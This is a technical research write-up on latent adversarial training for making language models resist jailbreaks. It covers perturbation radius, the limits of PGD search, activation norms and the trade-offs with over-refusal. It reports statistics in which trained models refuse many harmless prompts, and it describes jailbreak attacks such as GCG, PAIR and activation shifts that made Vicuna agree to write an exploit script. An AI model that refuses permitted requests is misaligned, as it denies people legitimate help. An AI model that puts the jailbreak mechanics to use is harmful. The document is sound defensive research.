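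*Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on the linearized loss generally works worse than training on adversarial examples, because the loss is highly nonlinear. It proposes linearizing the network's outputs instead, but not the loss function. In the example above, this gives exactly 2.1 because the log-odds are linear in the perturbation. The idea is promising for small perturbation sets in that paper because its networks have piecewise linear outputs. A transformer's outputs are not piecewise linear, since attention multiplies activations together and applies a softmax.

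### Robustness as regularization

Regularization adds a penalty to the training loss, usually on the size of the weights, to keep a model from overfitting its training data. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that for certain linear classifiers, regularization is equivalent to robust optimization.

Their classifier predicts a label $y_i$ of 1 or −1 from the sign of $w^\top x_i+b$. Its hinge loss is $\max(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b),\,0)$, which is zero once the prediction is right by a margin of at least 1. An adversary may move all the training points, but the lengths of the moves can add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier gets every training point right, then

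$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2\le c}\ \sum_i\max\big(1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-\delta_i)+b),0\big)\ =\ \sum_i\max\big(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b),0\big)+c\,\|w\|_2$$

This is because every classifier misclassifies at least one point, and an adversary that uses the whole budget on that point can raise the loss by exactly $c\|w\|_2$. Spreading the budget over several points cannot raise it further, since a move of length 1 never raises the hinge loss by more than $\|w\|_2$. The equation holds for every $w$ and $b$, not just the best ones. With other norms, the penalty becomes a dual norm.

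Two of this result's conditions usually fail in latent adversarial training. One is that the adversary has a single budget for the whole training set, whereas latent adversarial training gives each prompt its own. Take $w=(3,4)$, $c=0.1$ and three points whose values of $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$ are 3, 0.8 and −0.5. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.2 and 1.5, or 1.7 in total. A shared budget raises the total to 2.2. With a budget of 0.1 for each point, the second and third losses both rise by 0.5, so the total is 2.7. The first loss stays at 0, so the total is no longer the clean loss plus a fixed multiple of $\|w\|_2$. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as overly conservative because such budgets allow the worst disturbance at every point simultaneously.

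The formula also requires training data that cannot be classified perfectly. If the classifier above got every point right with a value of at least 3, perturbations within a budget of 0.1 could do no damage, but the formula would still add 0.5. The penalty is then only an upper bound on the damage. A large language model can often fit a fine-tuning set almost perfectly, so this case is more relevant.

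*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) uses a dual-norm penalty to derive an upper bound on the adversarial objective for classifiers in general, and the bound is tight when the classifier is linear. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses a similar penalty for deep networks, but the resulting upper bound is only approximate because the derivation drops the higher-order terms.

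### Kernel machines, the closest solvable relative

A kernel machine sends its input through a fixed nonlinear map and applies a linear model with weights $w$ to the resulting features. Perturbing the features is therefore like latent adversarial training with a fixed lower part and a linear upper part. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inner maximum can be solved exactly when the adversary perturbs the features instead of the inputs. For squared error, this is because an adversary that can move the features by up to $\varepsilon$ can always raise the absolute error from $|r|$ to $|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|$ but no further.

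Xu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, a small change to the input causes only a limited change in the features. A large enough ball of feature perturbations therefore covers all small input attacks. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2}$, moving an input by a distance of 1 moves its features by 0.89, so a ball of radius 0.89 covers every input attack of size up to 1. But nearly all of that ball consists of feature vectors that no input produces. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes such Euclidean sets as often over-conservative. The same criticism applies to a ball of activations, and the developer also has no formula for how far a rewritten prompt can move the activations.

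### Projected gradient descent can miss the worst perturbation

Any perturbation that PGD finds is in the allowed set, so its loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in that set. A guarantee requires an upper bound, which duality provides when the constraints are linear.

Suppose one number $\delta$ between −1 and 1 describes the perturbation, and it changes the loss by $0.2\delta-\delta^3$. The slope at zero is 0.2, so PGD started there moves to the right and settles at $\delta=0.26$, where the loss has risen by only 0.03. The worst perturbation is $\delta=-1$, which raises the loss by 0.8. The first-order formula predicts a maximum rise of 0.2, far more than PGD finds but only a quarter of the true maximum. Starting PGD from random points would help, but only 37% of them lead to −1.

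An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much the quality of the search can matter. To save computation, they searched for perturbations on a pruned copy of a 1.4-billion-parameter sentiment classifier, then trained the full model against the perturbations they found. The nominal set of allowed perturbations stayed the same. Without pruning, a strong suffix attack (GCG, which uses gradients to choose tokens) succeeded against the trained model 26% of the time. With a quarter of the copy's neurons removed, the attack succeeded 33% of the time if they kept the neurons most important to the loss, but 95% of the time if they removed neurons at random. With half removed, it succeeded 89% of the time even when they kept the most important neurons.

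The perturbations a model trains against depend on the search method as well as the radius and layer. A developer who gets poor results may have chosen the wrong set of allowed perturbations, or may have searched the right one badly. Low loss under projected gradient descent (PGD) may only mean that the search has become ineffective. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) points to several defences that need little compute and seemed robust until researchers tried stronger attacks.

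### Where duality still works

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found a place for exact robust optimization in language-model training by applying it to the weights of the training examples. Ordinary training averages the adversarial losses $\ell_i$ equally. Their method, WARDEN, lets a second adversary shift weight towards the examples with the highest losses, as long as the new weights $Q$ stay within a KL divergence $r$ of the equal weights $P$. Leaving out a term they add for numerical stability, duality gives

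$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le r}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\ =\ \min_{s\ge0}\ \Big\{s\,r+s\log\mathbb E_P\big[e^{\ell/s}\big]\Big\}$$

Maximizing the average loss over the weights on thousands of examples reduces to a search for one number $s$, because the average loss is linear in those weights, however complicated the network is. An example with loss $\ell_i$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\ell_i/s}$. For three examples with losses of 1, 1 and 4, the one with loss 4 gets 91% of the weight at $s=1$ and 40% at $s=10$.

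On Mistral-7B, reweighting reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 44% to 21% for one training method and from 10% to just under 6% for another. On Llama-3-8B, one variant reduced the average success rate to zero, but the model's score on simple harmless queries fell to 65%. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little. Duality also doesn't guarantee that the perturbations are the worst ones allowed, because the losses $\ell_i$ come from a gradient search that may have missed worse ones.

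### Two safe perturbations can have an unsafe average

Replacing a linear constraint's uncertainty set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it, does not change which solutions satisfy the constraint. Gorissen and colleagues note that nonlinear problems are an exception.

A single ReLU neuron is enough to break the rule. Suppose the model misbehaves when two features are both active, meaning $\min(\delta_1,\delta_2)>0.5$. The network can compute this minimum as $\delta_1-\max(\delta_1-\delta_2,0)$, where the second term is the ReLU. The perturbations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both harmless because each has a minimum of 0, but their average, (1, 1), has a minimum of 1 and triggers the failure.

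For a neural network, training against each direction in a list separately does not establish robustness to combinations of those directions. The penalty table does not show this limitation, because a list containing every axis direction with both signs has the same first-order penalty as the L1 ball, which is the list's convex hull. Training at one fixed length also does not establish robustness to shorter perturbations. A large perturbation may turn the output into gibberish, while the same perturbation at half the length produces a fluent harmful answer.

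The rule requires the safe perturbations to form a convex set. Linearity guarantees this. A loss that is convex in $\delta$ also guarantees it, but the worst case can then be hard to find. The developer has no reason to expect either condition to hold for a deep network.

### Random errors and chosen attacks

The probability bounds of robust optimization justify surprisingly small sets, but they assume a linear constraint and independent random errors, and a jailbreak is not a random error. An attacker who could choose the perturbation freely would point it entirely in the harmful direction, which random errors in 4,096 dimensions almost never do. Suppose a linear constraint holds with no slack over a ball of radius 3.09, which limits random failures to 0.1%. The attacker could still violate it every time with a perturbation of length 4.

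Real attackers are somewhere in between. They choose words rather than activations, so there are many perturbations they can't produce, but they can keep trying and use whatever works. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier with adversarial latent perturbations, with ordinary attacks on the input, and, as a control, with random latent perturbations of the same size. The models with the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness all came from latent adversarial training. This fits the geometry, since random perturbations rarely push far in the directions that matter.

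The argument that the set of allowed perturbations doesn't have to include the likely ones also assumes that the failure boundary is flat. For a neural network, the developer can find out whether resistance to small perturbations extends to larger ones only by testing with real prompts.

### Adding one violated case at a time

Latent adversarial training resembles the adversarial approach in robust optimization, which repeatedly searches for a case that violates the constraint and adds it to the problem. However, it lacks that approach's guarantee that the solution works for every allowed perturbation. For example, suppose robust optimization is used to find the largest $x$ that satisfies $(2+\zeta)x\le1$ whenever $|\zeta|\le1$. Starting with only the case $\zeta=0$ gives $x=1/2$. A search then finds a violation at $\zeta=1$, where the left side is 1.5. Adding this case reduces $x$ to 1/3.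 A new search finds no violation, so the procedure stops with a solution proven to satisfy the constraint for every allowed $\zeta$.

| | Adding violated cases | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Search | must find a violation if one exists | PGD, which can miss one |
| Earlier cases | remain in the problem | usually dropped after the update |
| Update | solves the enlarged problem again | takes one or a few gradient steps |
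| Stopping | when no violation remains | after a chosen number of steps |

Forgetting earlier cases can stop the training from settling. Suppose the loss is $\zeta x$ and $\zeta$ may be 1 or −1, so $x=0$ minimizes the worst-case loss. If training starts at $x=0.05$ with steps of 0.1, the adversary picks $\zeta=1$ and the update moves $x$ to −0.05. The adversary then picks $\zeta=-1$, and $x$ returns to 0.05. A solver that kept both cases would find zero immediately. Smaller steps reduce the swings here, but nothing guarantees that training a network this way approaches a good solution.

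Old perturbations are hard to reuse because the uncertainty set moves during training. Steel prices do not depend on how much steel the buyer orders, but the activations $f_\theta(x)$ change whenever training changes the lower layers. An old $\delta$ added to the new activations is a different case and may no longer be harmful. Text attacks do not have this problem, since a prompt stays the same after an update. The version of R2D2 that He and colleagues tested keeps a pool of earlier attacks and refreshes it during training. On a sentiment classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, it used about 22 times as much computation per step as latent adversarial training, yet GCG succeeded 58% of the time against R2D2 and 2% of the time against latent adversarial training. More rounds might have improved R2D2, but keeping old attacks evidently did not make up for its slower search.

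### What recent theorems assume

A few theorems from 2025 and 2026 address adversarial training of transformers directly. Most concern in-context learning, where a prompt contains worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a task and the model must answer a new query $x$ without any change to its weights.

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) study a single layer of linear attention, meaning attention without the softmax. The tasks are linear regressions with Gaussian data, and the adversary perturbs the last $M$ examples in the prompt, which stand for a jailbreak suffix. Even in this setting they could not solve the inner maximum, so they analysed training on a closed-form upper bound. For training that starts from a special initialization and runs for infinite time, they obtain an error bound whose attack-dependent term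 grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$, where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of examples perturbed in training and at test time. Up to constants, that term is the same for 10 perturbed examples in training and 100 at test time as it is for 1 in each.

The paper's experiments on five language models partly support the theorem. The success rate of GCG followed the predicted ratio on all five, but the relation was weak or absent for several other suffix attacks, in some cases because those attacks almost never succeeded after training. Lengthening the training suffix hardly helped against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the whole request. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B stayed between 42% and 55% at every length, which is unsurprising because the theorem covers only suffixes.

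Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, extend this model to perturbations of embeddings, which is latent adversarial training at the first layer. They add a linear embedding matrix with singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ and assume that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. For attacks of size $\rho$ on the last $M$ of $N$ examples, their bound on the error is, up to constants,

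$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+1$$

The bound falls as the training radius ε grows, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why embedding perturbations protect against text attacks. With two singular values of 1, the fraction is 2 without perturbations, 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2. But the bound can fall because the model has become useless. If the embedding matrix stays fixed, their formula for the trained model shrinks towards zero as ε grows, so the model gives nearly the same answer to every query. This makes it very hard to attack, and the constant term in the bound hides its error. The fraction depends only on the size of ε relative to the embeddings, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

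Their experiments fix the radius at 0.05, so they do not test its effect. They test a different consequence of the bound, a new penalty that keeps the singular values close together. With the penalty, Vicuna-7B's win rate against a reference model rose from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rate rose from 13% to 16%. However, the runs with the penalty also used a lower weight on the safety loss, 0.1 instead of 0.5. The gain in usefulness may come largely from that change, especially since varying the strength of the penalty had little consistent effect.

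Kumano gets a stronger result in a different setting. Each task has two classes with Gaussian inputs, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$ up to a rotation, and the adversary perturbs only the query. The radius must be smaller than $\|\mu\|_2$, since otherwise the adversary could cancel the difference between the classes. A linear transformer with enough layers, trained adversarially on many such tasks, then approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach, even on new tasks. The best classifier has the weights

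$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where $\tau$ grows with the radius. This is the form of ridge regression, a standard regularized method, so robustness again acts as regularization. Suppose the classes are centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with variances of 0.1 and 1. The ordinary classifier weights the features 10 to 1, because the first is much less noisy. At a radius of 1.04, the robust classifier weights them 1.8 to 1. Its error under attack is 28% instead of 43%, but its error on clean inputs rises from 0.05% to 0.7%.

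He et al. analyse ordinary softmax attention in language-model classifiers. Their defence is a small module trained to restore perturbed activations to their clean values. They assume that the attacked tokens all lie inside the window the module covers, that the weights are bounded, and that attention changes smoothly near the clean activations. They prove that if the module restores every token in the window to within an error $e$, the output of the next attention layer changes by at most a constant times $e$. The constant grows with the window, and is 22 for a window of 20 tokens if all the other constants are 1. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a module, and PGD cannot verify that one works for every perturbation in the set.

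Fu and colleagues, and Fu and Wang, also prove their results for training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, whereas developers train on the lower bound that PGD provides. A low upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is low, but the loss under PGD may be low only because the attack was weak.

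## How large should the perturbations be, and what does size cost?

Assogba and colleagues trained four models with the same radius of 6, while Chen and colleagues used a strength of 1.5 for two of their models and 15 for the third. A developer has to know the norm of the activations to judge either choice.

### Radius relative to activation length

Models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to attention or the per-token network. If a developer multiplied the embeddings and everything the layers add to them by ten, the model would give practically the same answers, but the adversary would need a radius of 60 to do the damage it previously did with 6. So the relevant quantity is the length of the perturbation divided by the length, or norm, of the activation. A perturbation of length 6 at right angles to an activation turns it by 23 degrees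 if the activation has length 14, but by less than one degree if it has length 430.

Activation norms grow with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model tested, at rates that differ even between models of the same family. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, the norm grew by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B, 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compares five layers in each of three models and reports growth by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At every layer compared, however, the activations of GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times as long as Llama's. Norms also grow with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

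A radius equal to 40% of the norm at the first of those Llama layers is less than 5% of the norm at the last. A developer who attacks several layers at once can correct for this by setting

$$\varepsilon_l = c\,m_l$$

where $m_l$ is the typical norm at layer $l$ and $c$ is one fraction for all layers. Researchers who steer models, meaning that they add a chosen vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, already do something similar. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the strength is a fraction of each token's own norm, and the experiments try fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

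One typical norm per layer is usually accurate enough for setting the radius. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the norms within each layer is at most 4.3% of their mean in Qwen2.5-7B and 13.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. The main exception is the first token of the prompt. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that its norm can be far larger than the others in Llama and Qwen models. Suppose 99 tokens have a norm of 14 and the first has a norm of 1,400. The mean is then about 28, twice the typical value, but the median is still 14. Scaling the radius by each token's own norm would also let the adversary make perturbations a hundred times larger at the first token than at the others.

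Chen and colleagues used a perturbation strength of 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, all at layer 10. Differences in activation norm probably explain much of this gap. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) steered the moral judgments of the same Qwen model and of Llama-3.1-8B. A strength of 60 in Qwen and 2 in Llama had qualitatively the same effects, because both were about 14% of the activation norm. That implies a norm of about 430 for Qwen at layer 10 and 14 for Llama at layer 11. By these estimates, Chen and colleagues' perturbations were 3.5% of the activation norm in Qwen and 11% in Llama.

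The Qwen figure is uncertain, however. Shi attributes the norm of 430 to storing the model's weights in 4-bit precision and says the norm is about 50 in 16-bit models, but did not repeat the experiment at full precision. This explanation is doubtful because 4-bit storage only rounds the weights and should not make activations eight times as long. If the norm were 50, the strength of 15 would be 30% of the activation's length instead of 3.5%. Developers copying a published setting therefore need the norm from the same model, layer and numerical precision.

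### What happens as the strength grows?

Chen and colleagues varied the strength λ on Qwen2.5-7B and measured both the adversary and the trained model. They used StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores how far an answer complies with a harmful request. As λ rose from 5 to 15, the answers produced under perturbation became more harmful and more varied, and the trained model became much more resistant to jailbreaks. Above 15, those answers became even more varied but less harmful. The trained model became slightly less resistant and refused clearly more harmless requests, and its win rate fell on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

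Chen and colleagues fix the perturbation's length at exactly λ, so at λ = 20 the adversary can no longer use a perturbation of length 15. If λ were instead a maximum length, increasing it could not weaken a perfect adversary, because every shorter perturbation would still be allowed. Their adversary also searches for perturbations that cause large and varied shifts in a deeper layer, whether or not the resulting answers are harmful. A very long perturbation can cause a large shift by making the model incoherent, and training against incoherent answers gives little protection against a jailbreak that produces a fluent one. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute the decline to strong perturbations pushing activations outside the range the model normally uses.

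In a simpler experiment, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024, *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*) also found that longer perturbations are not always more harmful. They shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions in Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 32 layers. When the request was for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, the model still refused after a shift of length 5 at layer 1, but agreed to write the script at length 30. At length 80 it produced a fragment of a refusal, and at 100 it began a slide presentation on the subject.

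Over many requests, the refusal rate started above 99% and dropped most steeply at shifts of length about 10 to 20 for layer 0. At deeper layers, the steepest drop came at longer shifts, as expected if norms grow with depth. These distances are a poor choice of radius for an adversary that can choose its direction. A random shift of length 15 in 4,096 dimensions has a component of only about 0.2 along any given direction, so an adversary that knows a harmful direction may need a much shorter perturbation. Gao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal only if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Gibberish therefore counts as a successful attack, and part of the drop in refusals may come from shifts that merely broke the model.

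Experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, give more evidence that early layers need a smaller radius. Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training with RMU. At a chosen layer, RMU trains the model to replace its activations for texts on dangerous biology or hacking with a fixed random vector, and to leave its activations for other texts unchanged. When the adversary attacked two layers before the RMU layer, the model failed to unlearn unless the radius was smaller. Attacking one layer before the RMU layer worked best.

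Growing norms can explain only part of this. In the three models of *Intrinsic Structure*, the norm grew by between 8% and 33% per layer, so moving the attack one layer earlier makes a fixed radius only modestly larger relative to the norm. An earlier perturbation also passes through one more layer, which may amplify it. Similarly, in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large steering coefficients reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a knowledge test most when applied to early layers. Setting the radius to a constant fraction of the norm is therefore a reasonable starting point, but early layers may need a smaller fraction.

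Changing the radius after training requires retraining the model. Assogba and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with their own steering defence, whose strength a developer can adjust while the model is in use. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering was about as safe as latent adversarial training and preserved much more of the model's usefulness, measured as the average of its scores for knowledge, instruction following and fluency. On the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety than steering. Their training radius of 6 is about 43% of the length of a Llama activation near layer 11, using Shi's norm of 14. That may have been too large for Llama, but the comparison includes only one radius, so it does not show whether a smaller one would have done better.

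### Over-refusal as the price of robustness

In robust optimization, conservatism is the performance that a decision maker gives up in ordinary cases to guard against bad ones. For a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the closest equivalent is over-refusal. OR-Bench measures this by giving the model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and counting how many it refuses. For example, asking how to kill a computer process is harmless, but the word "kill" often appears in harmful requests.

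Chen and colleagues compared five training methods on three models: targeted LAT; their own method, which trains against 64 directions at once; ReFAT, which removes a single refusal direction; Deep-Refusal, which removes refusal directions at random layers and tokens; and DAT, which trains on a wider range of generated prompts.

| Percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
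|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.6 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.5 | 38.4 | 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 16.7 | 29.9 | 3.6 |
| Deep-Refusal | 18.1 | 32.3 | 3.9 |
| DAT | 15.4 | 27.4 | 3.3 |
| Multi-direction method | 12.5 | 19.5 | 4.2 |

Every method increased over-refusal on every model. Targeted LAT had the highest rate on all of them, raising Llama's from 10% to 38%. The multi-direction method had the lowest rate of the five methods on Qwen and Llama, but three others had lower rates on Mistral.

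The table compares methods that differ in how they build perturbations and what they do with harmless prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Only the sweep of λ changes the strength while keeping the method the same. Chen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 OR-Bench prompts for training, separate from those in the test. A developer without similar training data may see more over-refusal.

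Developers who rely on general tests of ability can miss over-refusal almost entirely. On Llama, targeted LAT raised over-refusal by 28 percentage points, but the model's average score on three tests of science, arithmetic and truthfulness fell only from 63.9 to 61.9. Developers can also miss over-refusal if they test only easier harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and found that Llama-3-8B still complied with 99.8% of these after latent adversarial training, compared with 100% before. The training runs also differed, so the easier requests may not fully explain the smaller effect.

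### Choosing among equally robust models

Some over-refusal may add no robustness at all. Iancu and Trichakis found that robust solutions can be needlessly poor in ordinary cases, and the same applies here. Suppose two suppliers would both charge 12 per tonne in the worst case, but one normally charges 9 and the other 11. A solver that minimizes the worst-case price may choose either, even if the first supplier never charges more than the second.

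A solution is Pareto inefficient if some other solution does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. The two-stage remedy that Gorissen and colleagues describe first finds $z^*$, the lowest worst-case cost that any solution can achieve, and then solves

$$\min_x\ F(x,\bar\zeta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_{\zeta\in\mathcal Z}F(x,\zeta)\le z^*$$

where $F$ is the cost and $\bar\zeta$ is the ordinary case.

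Latent adversarial training has the same difficulty in an extreme form. Without a loss on harmless prompts (the benign loss), a model that refuses every request would score as well in training as an equally resistant one that still answers harmless questions.

Unlike the two-stage remedy, however, training usually minimizes the sum of the two losses, so it can give up robustness to improve ordinary answers. Suppose training could produce any of three models:

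| Model | Loss under attack | Loss on harmless prompts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Model A is Pareto inefficient, because B resists attacks equally well and is better on harmless prompts. A developer who uses the two-stage remedy gets B, while one who minimizes the sum of the losses gets C, which is less robust. If the developer counts the loss under attack four times, B has the lowest total, at 0.60, compared with 0.90 for A and 0.65 for C. Changing either the radius or the weights of the losses can increase over-refusal, so a sweep of the radius is hard to interpret unless the developer keeps the weights fixed.

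Nobody can compute $z^*$ for a neural network, but a developer can approximate the two-stage remedy by training several models, discarding those that fail a chosen standard of robustness, and keeping the remaining model with the least over-refusal.

The form of the benign loss also matters. Plain fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in a dataset, even when the original model would have written better ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that this harms capable models when the dataset is poor, so they used the KL penalty for Llama-3 instead. This penalty is small for small changes from the original model and much larger for big ones. Suppose the original model answers a harmless request with probability 0.95 and refuses it otherwise. The KL divergence is 0.017 if training lowers that probability to 0.90, and 0.33, about twenty times as large, if training lowers it to 0.60.

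Even with the KL penalty, adding embedding and latent attacks to refusal training lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The original model scored 63.8%. The penalty acts directly only on the harmless prompts in the training data. Ordinary conversations contain few requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so a model can stay close to the original on those conversations and still refuse many OR-Bench prompts.

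### A radius can make the two goals incompatible

If the radius is too large, no benign loss can prevent over-refusal. For example, if a harmful and a harmless prompt of equal length have activations 8 apart at the attacked layer, an adversary with a radius of 8 can turn the harmful prompt's activations into exactly those of the harmless one. The upper layers would then have to both refuse and answer given the same activations, which is impossible. If the adversary also perturbs harmless prompts, the conflict begins at a radius of 4, because each set of activations can move halfway towards the other.

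Kumano's theorem on linear transformers limits the radius for the same reason. In a language model, training can partly resolve the conflict by changing the lower layers to move the two prompts farther apart. But a perturbation set that forces the model to reorganize its activations like this is likely to have significant drawbacks. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones come into conflict with them first.

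The developer cannot find this limit from the norm alone. Activations of (100, 4) and (100, −4) both have a norm of about 100 but are only 8 apart, so a radius of 8% of the norm is enough to turn one into the other. The developer also needs to know how far real jailbreaks move activations and how close the activations of harmful and harmless prompts are.

### Setting the radius from measured distances

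Published measurements of these distances are scarce, and none directly gives a radius for the perturbations. Gao and colleagues took Vicuna-7B's activations on 8,556 harmful requests and drew a ball just large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the activations from jailbreak prompts fell inside, so jailbreaks tend to lie farther from the centre than plain harmful requests. But a perturbation in latent adversarial training starts from the activations of one request, not from the centre. If a request lies 8 units from the centre and its jailbreak version lies 10 units away, the jailbreak may have moved the request by anything from 2 to 18 units.

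*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compares the activations of starting prompts with those of failed and successful jailbreaks. The successful ones had moved farther from typical harmful prompts towards typical harmless ones, especially in Llama models, though the pattern was less uniform in Gemma-7B. The distances were measured after simplifying the activations with principal component analysis, so they leave out part of the movement. Still, the results suggest that movement in some directions contributes more to a jailbreak's success than total distance does.

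None of the training experiments described so far derived its radius from such distances, but a developer could combine the methods as follows.

1. Record the median activation norm at each layer under consideration, leaving out the first token and using the same numerical precision as in training.
2. Collect harmful requests together with jailbreak versions that succeed against the current model. Set aside some kinds of jailbreak for the final test.
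3. Measure how far each jailbreak moves the activations. For wrappers, Assogba and colleagues compare the words of the request on their own with the same words inside the wrapper. They average over the words and work with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. To set a radius, one would instead measure the length of the change at each token, since averaging first lets opposite changes cancel. Paraphrases share too few words with the original, so for these one can compare the last token of each prompt, the token that Gao and colleagues use.
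4. Put the same wrappers around harmless requests and measure the change again. A wrapper changes activations partly because it adds text and a new style, and these changes need not cause harmful answers. Assogba and colleagues similarly discard features that change in more than 95% of their pairs. Failed jailbreaks offer another comparison.
5. Choose a starting radius from what remains, and express it as a fraction of the norm.
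6. Train with several radii around that value, keeping the layers, data, loss weights and number of search steps the same. For each model, measure resistance to the jailbreaks set aside in step 2, over-refusal and general ability.

Suppose the median norm is 20, successful wrappers typically move each token by 5, and the part of that movement that is absent for harmless requests has length 3. The starting radius is then 3, or 15% of the norm, and a first sweep might use 0.75, 1.5, 3 and 6. A radius of 5 would probably be too large, because only some directions cause failure and covering every likely change is more conservative than necessary. The radius of 3 is only a first guess, since the adversary can choose its direction and may find a harmful perturbation much shorter than any that a known jailbreak causes.

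The developer must also check whether the training code limits the perturbation to each token separately or to the whole prompt, and measure the distance the same way. Attacks at several layers need a further correction, because the change that a jailbreak causes at layer 16 already includes the effects of its change at layer 8. An adversary that may use the full measured distance at both layers can therefore move the activations too far. The developer can check this by adding typical perturbations at layer 8 and measuring how much of the distance at layer 16 they produce.

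During the sweep, the developer should also record the lengths of the perturbations the search finds. If the lengths stay well below the radius, the search needs more steps or a higher learning rate before a larger radius can make a difference.

The sweep is practical for models of this size. Each of Sheshadri and colleagues' training runs took less than twelve hours, and all but the R2D2 baseline needed only one GPU, so five radii would take at most two and a half days. If several radii give similar resistance to the reserved jailbreaks, the smallest is usually best, because it leaves the most room between harmful and harmless prompts. If every radius that stops those jailbreaks also causes too much over-refusal, the developer has to change the shape of the perturbation set or the prompts it surrounds.

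## Should the set be a ball, or follow the way activations vary?

A ball lets the adversary move equally far in every direction. Sheshadri and colleagues call this "arguably unnatural" because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so they tried a set that extends further in the directions where activations vary more.

### How unevenly do activations vary?

*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measures the variance of activations in six language models. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, one of 3,584 directions holds at least 99% of the variance. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, two of 768 directions hold 90%. Variance is much less concentrated in the final layer of Pythia-70m, where it takes 309 of 512 directions to reach 90%. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that a layer's additions to Llama's residual stream also cluster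 in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Suppose an activation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviations 10 and 1. A ball of radius 5 around the mean extends only half a standard deviation along the first axis, and 62% of activations lie farther out than that. Along the second axis it extends five standard deviations, and only about one activation in 1.7 million lies beyond that. So the ball includes activations that the model almost never produces and excludes common ones.

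### The whitened set

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations at the chosen layer. The whitened set is

$$\mathcal U=\{\delta:\ \|\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\|_2\le\rho\}$$

where $\rho$ measures the perturbation in standard deviations. This set is an ellipsoid, so for a gradient $v$ the first-order penalty is $\rho\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$, and the worst perturbation is $\rho\,\Sigma v/\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$.

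In the two-dimensional example, we can compare the ellipse with a ball of radius 1 by giving them the same area. The ellipse has half-widths of $10\rho$ and $\rho$, so its area is $10\pi\rho^2$, which equals the ball's area when $\rho$ is about 0.316. Its half-widths are then 3.16 and 0.316. For the gradient (1, 1), the worst perturbation in the ball is (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 1.41. The worst in the ellipse is (3.15, 0.03), with a penalty of 3.18. The penalty more than doubles, but the perturbation is now almost entirely along the high-variance axis, even though the loss is equally sensitive to both axes.

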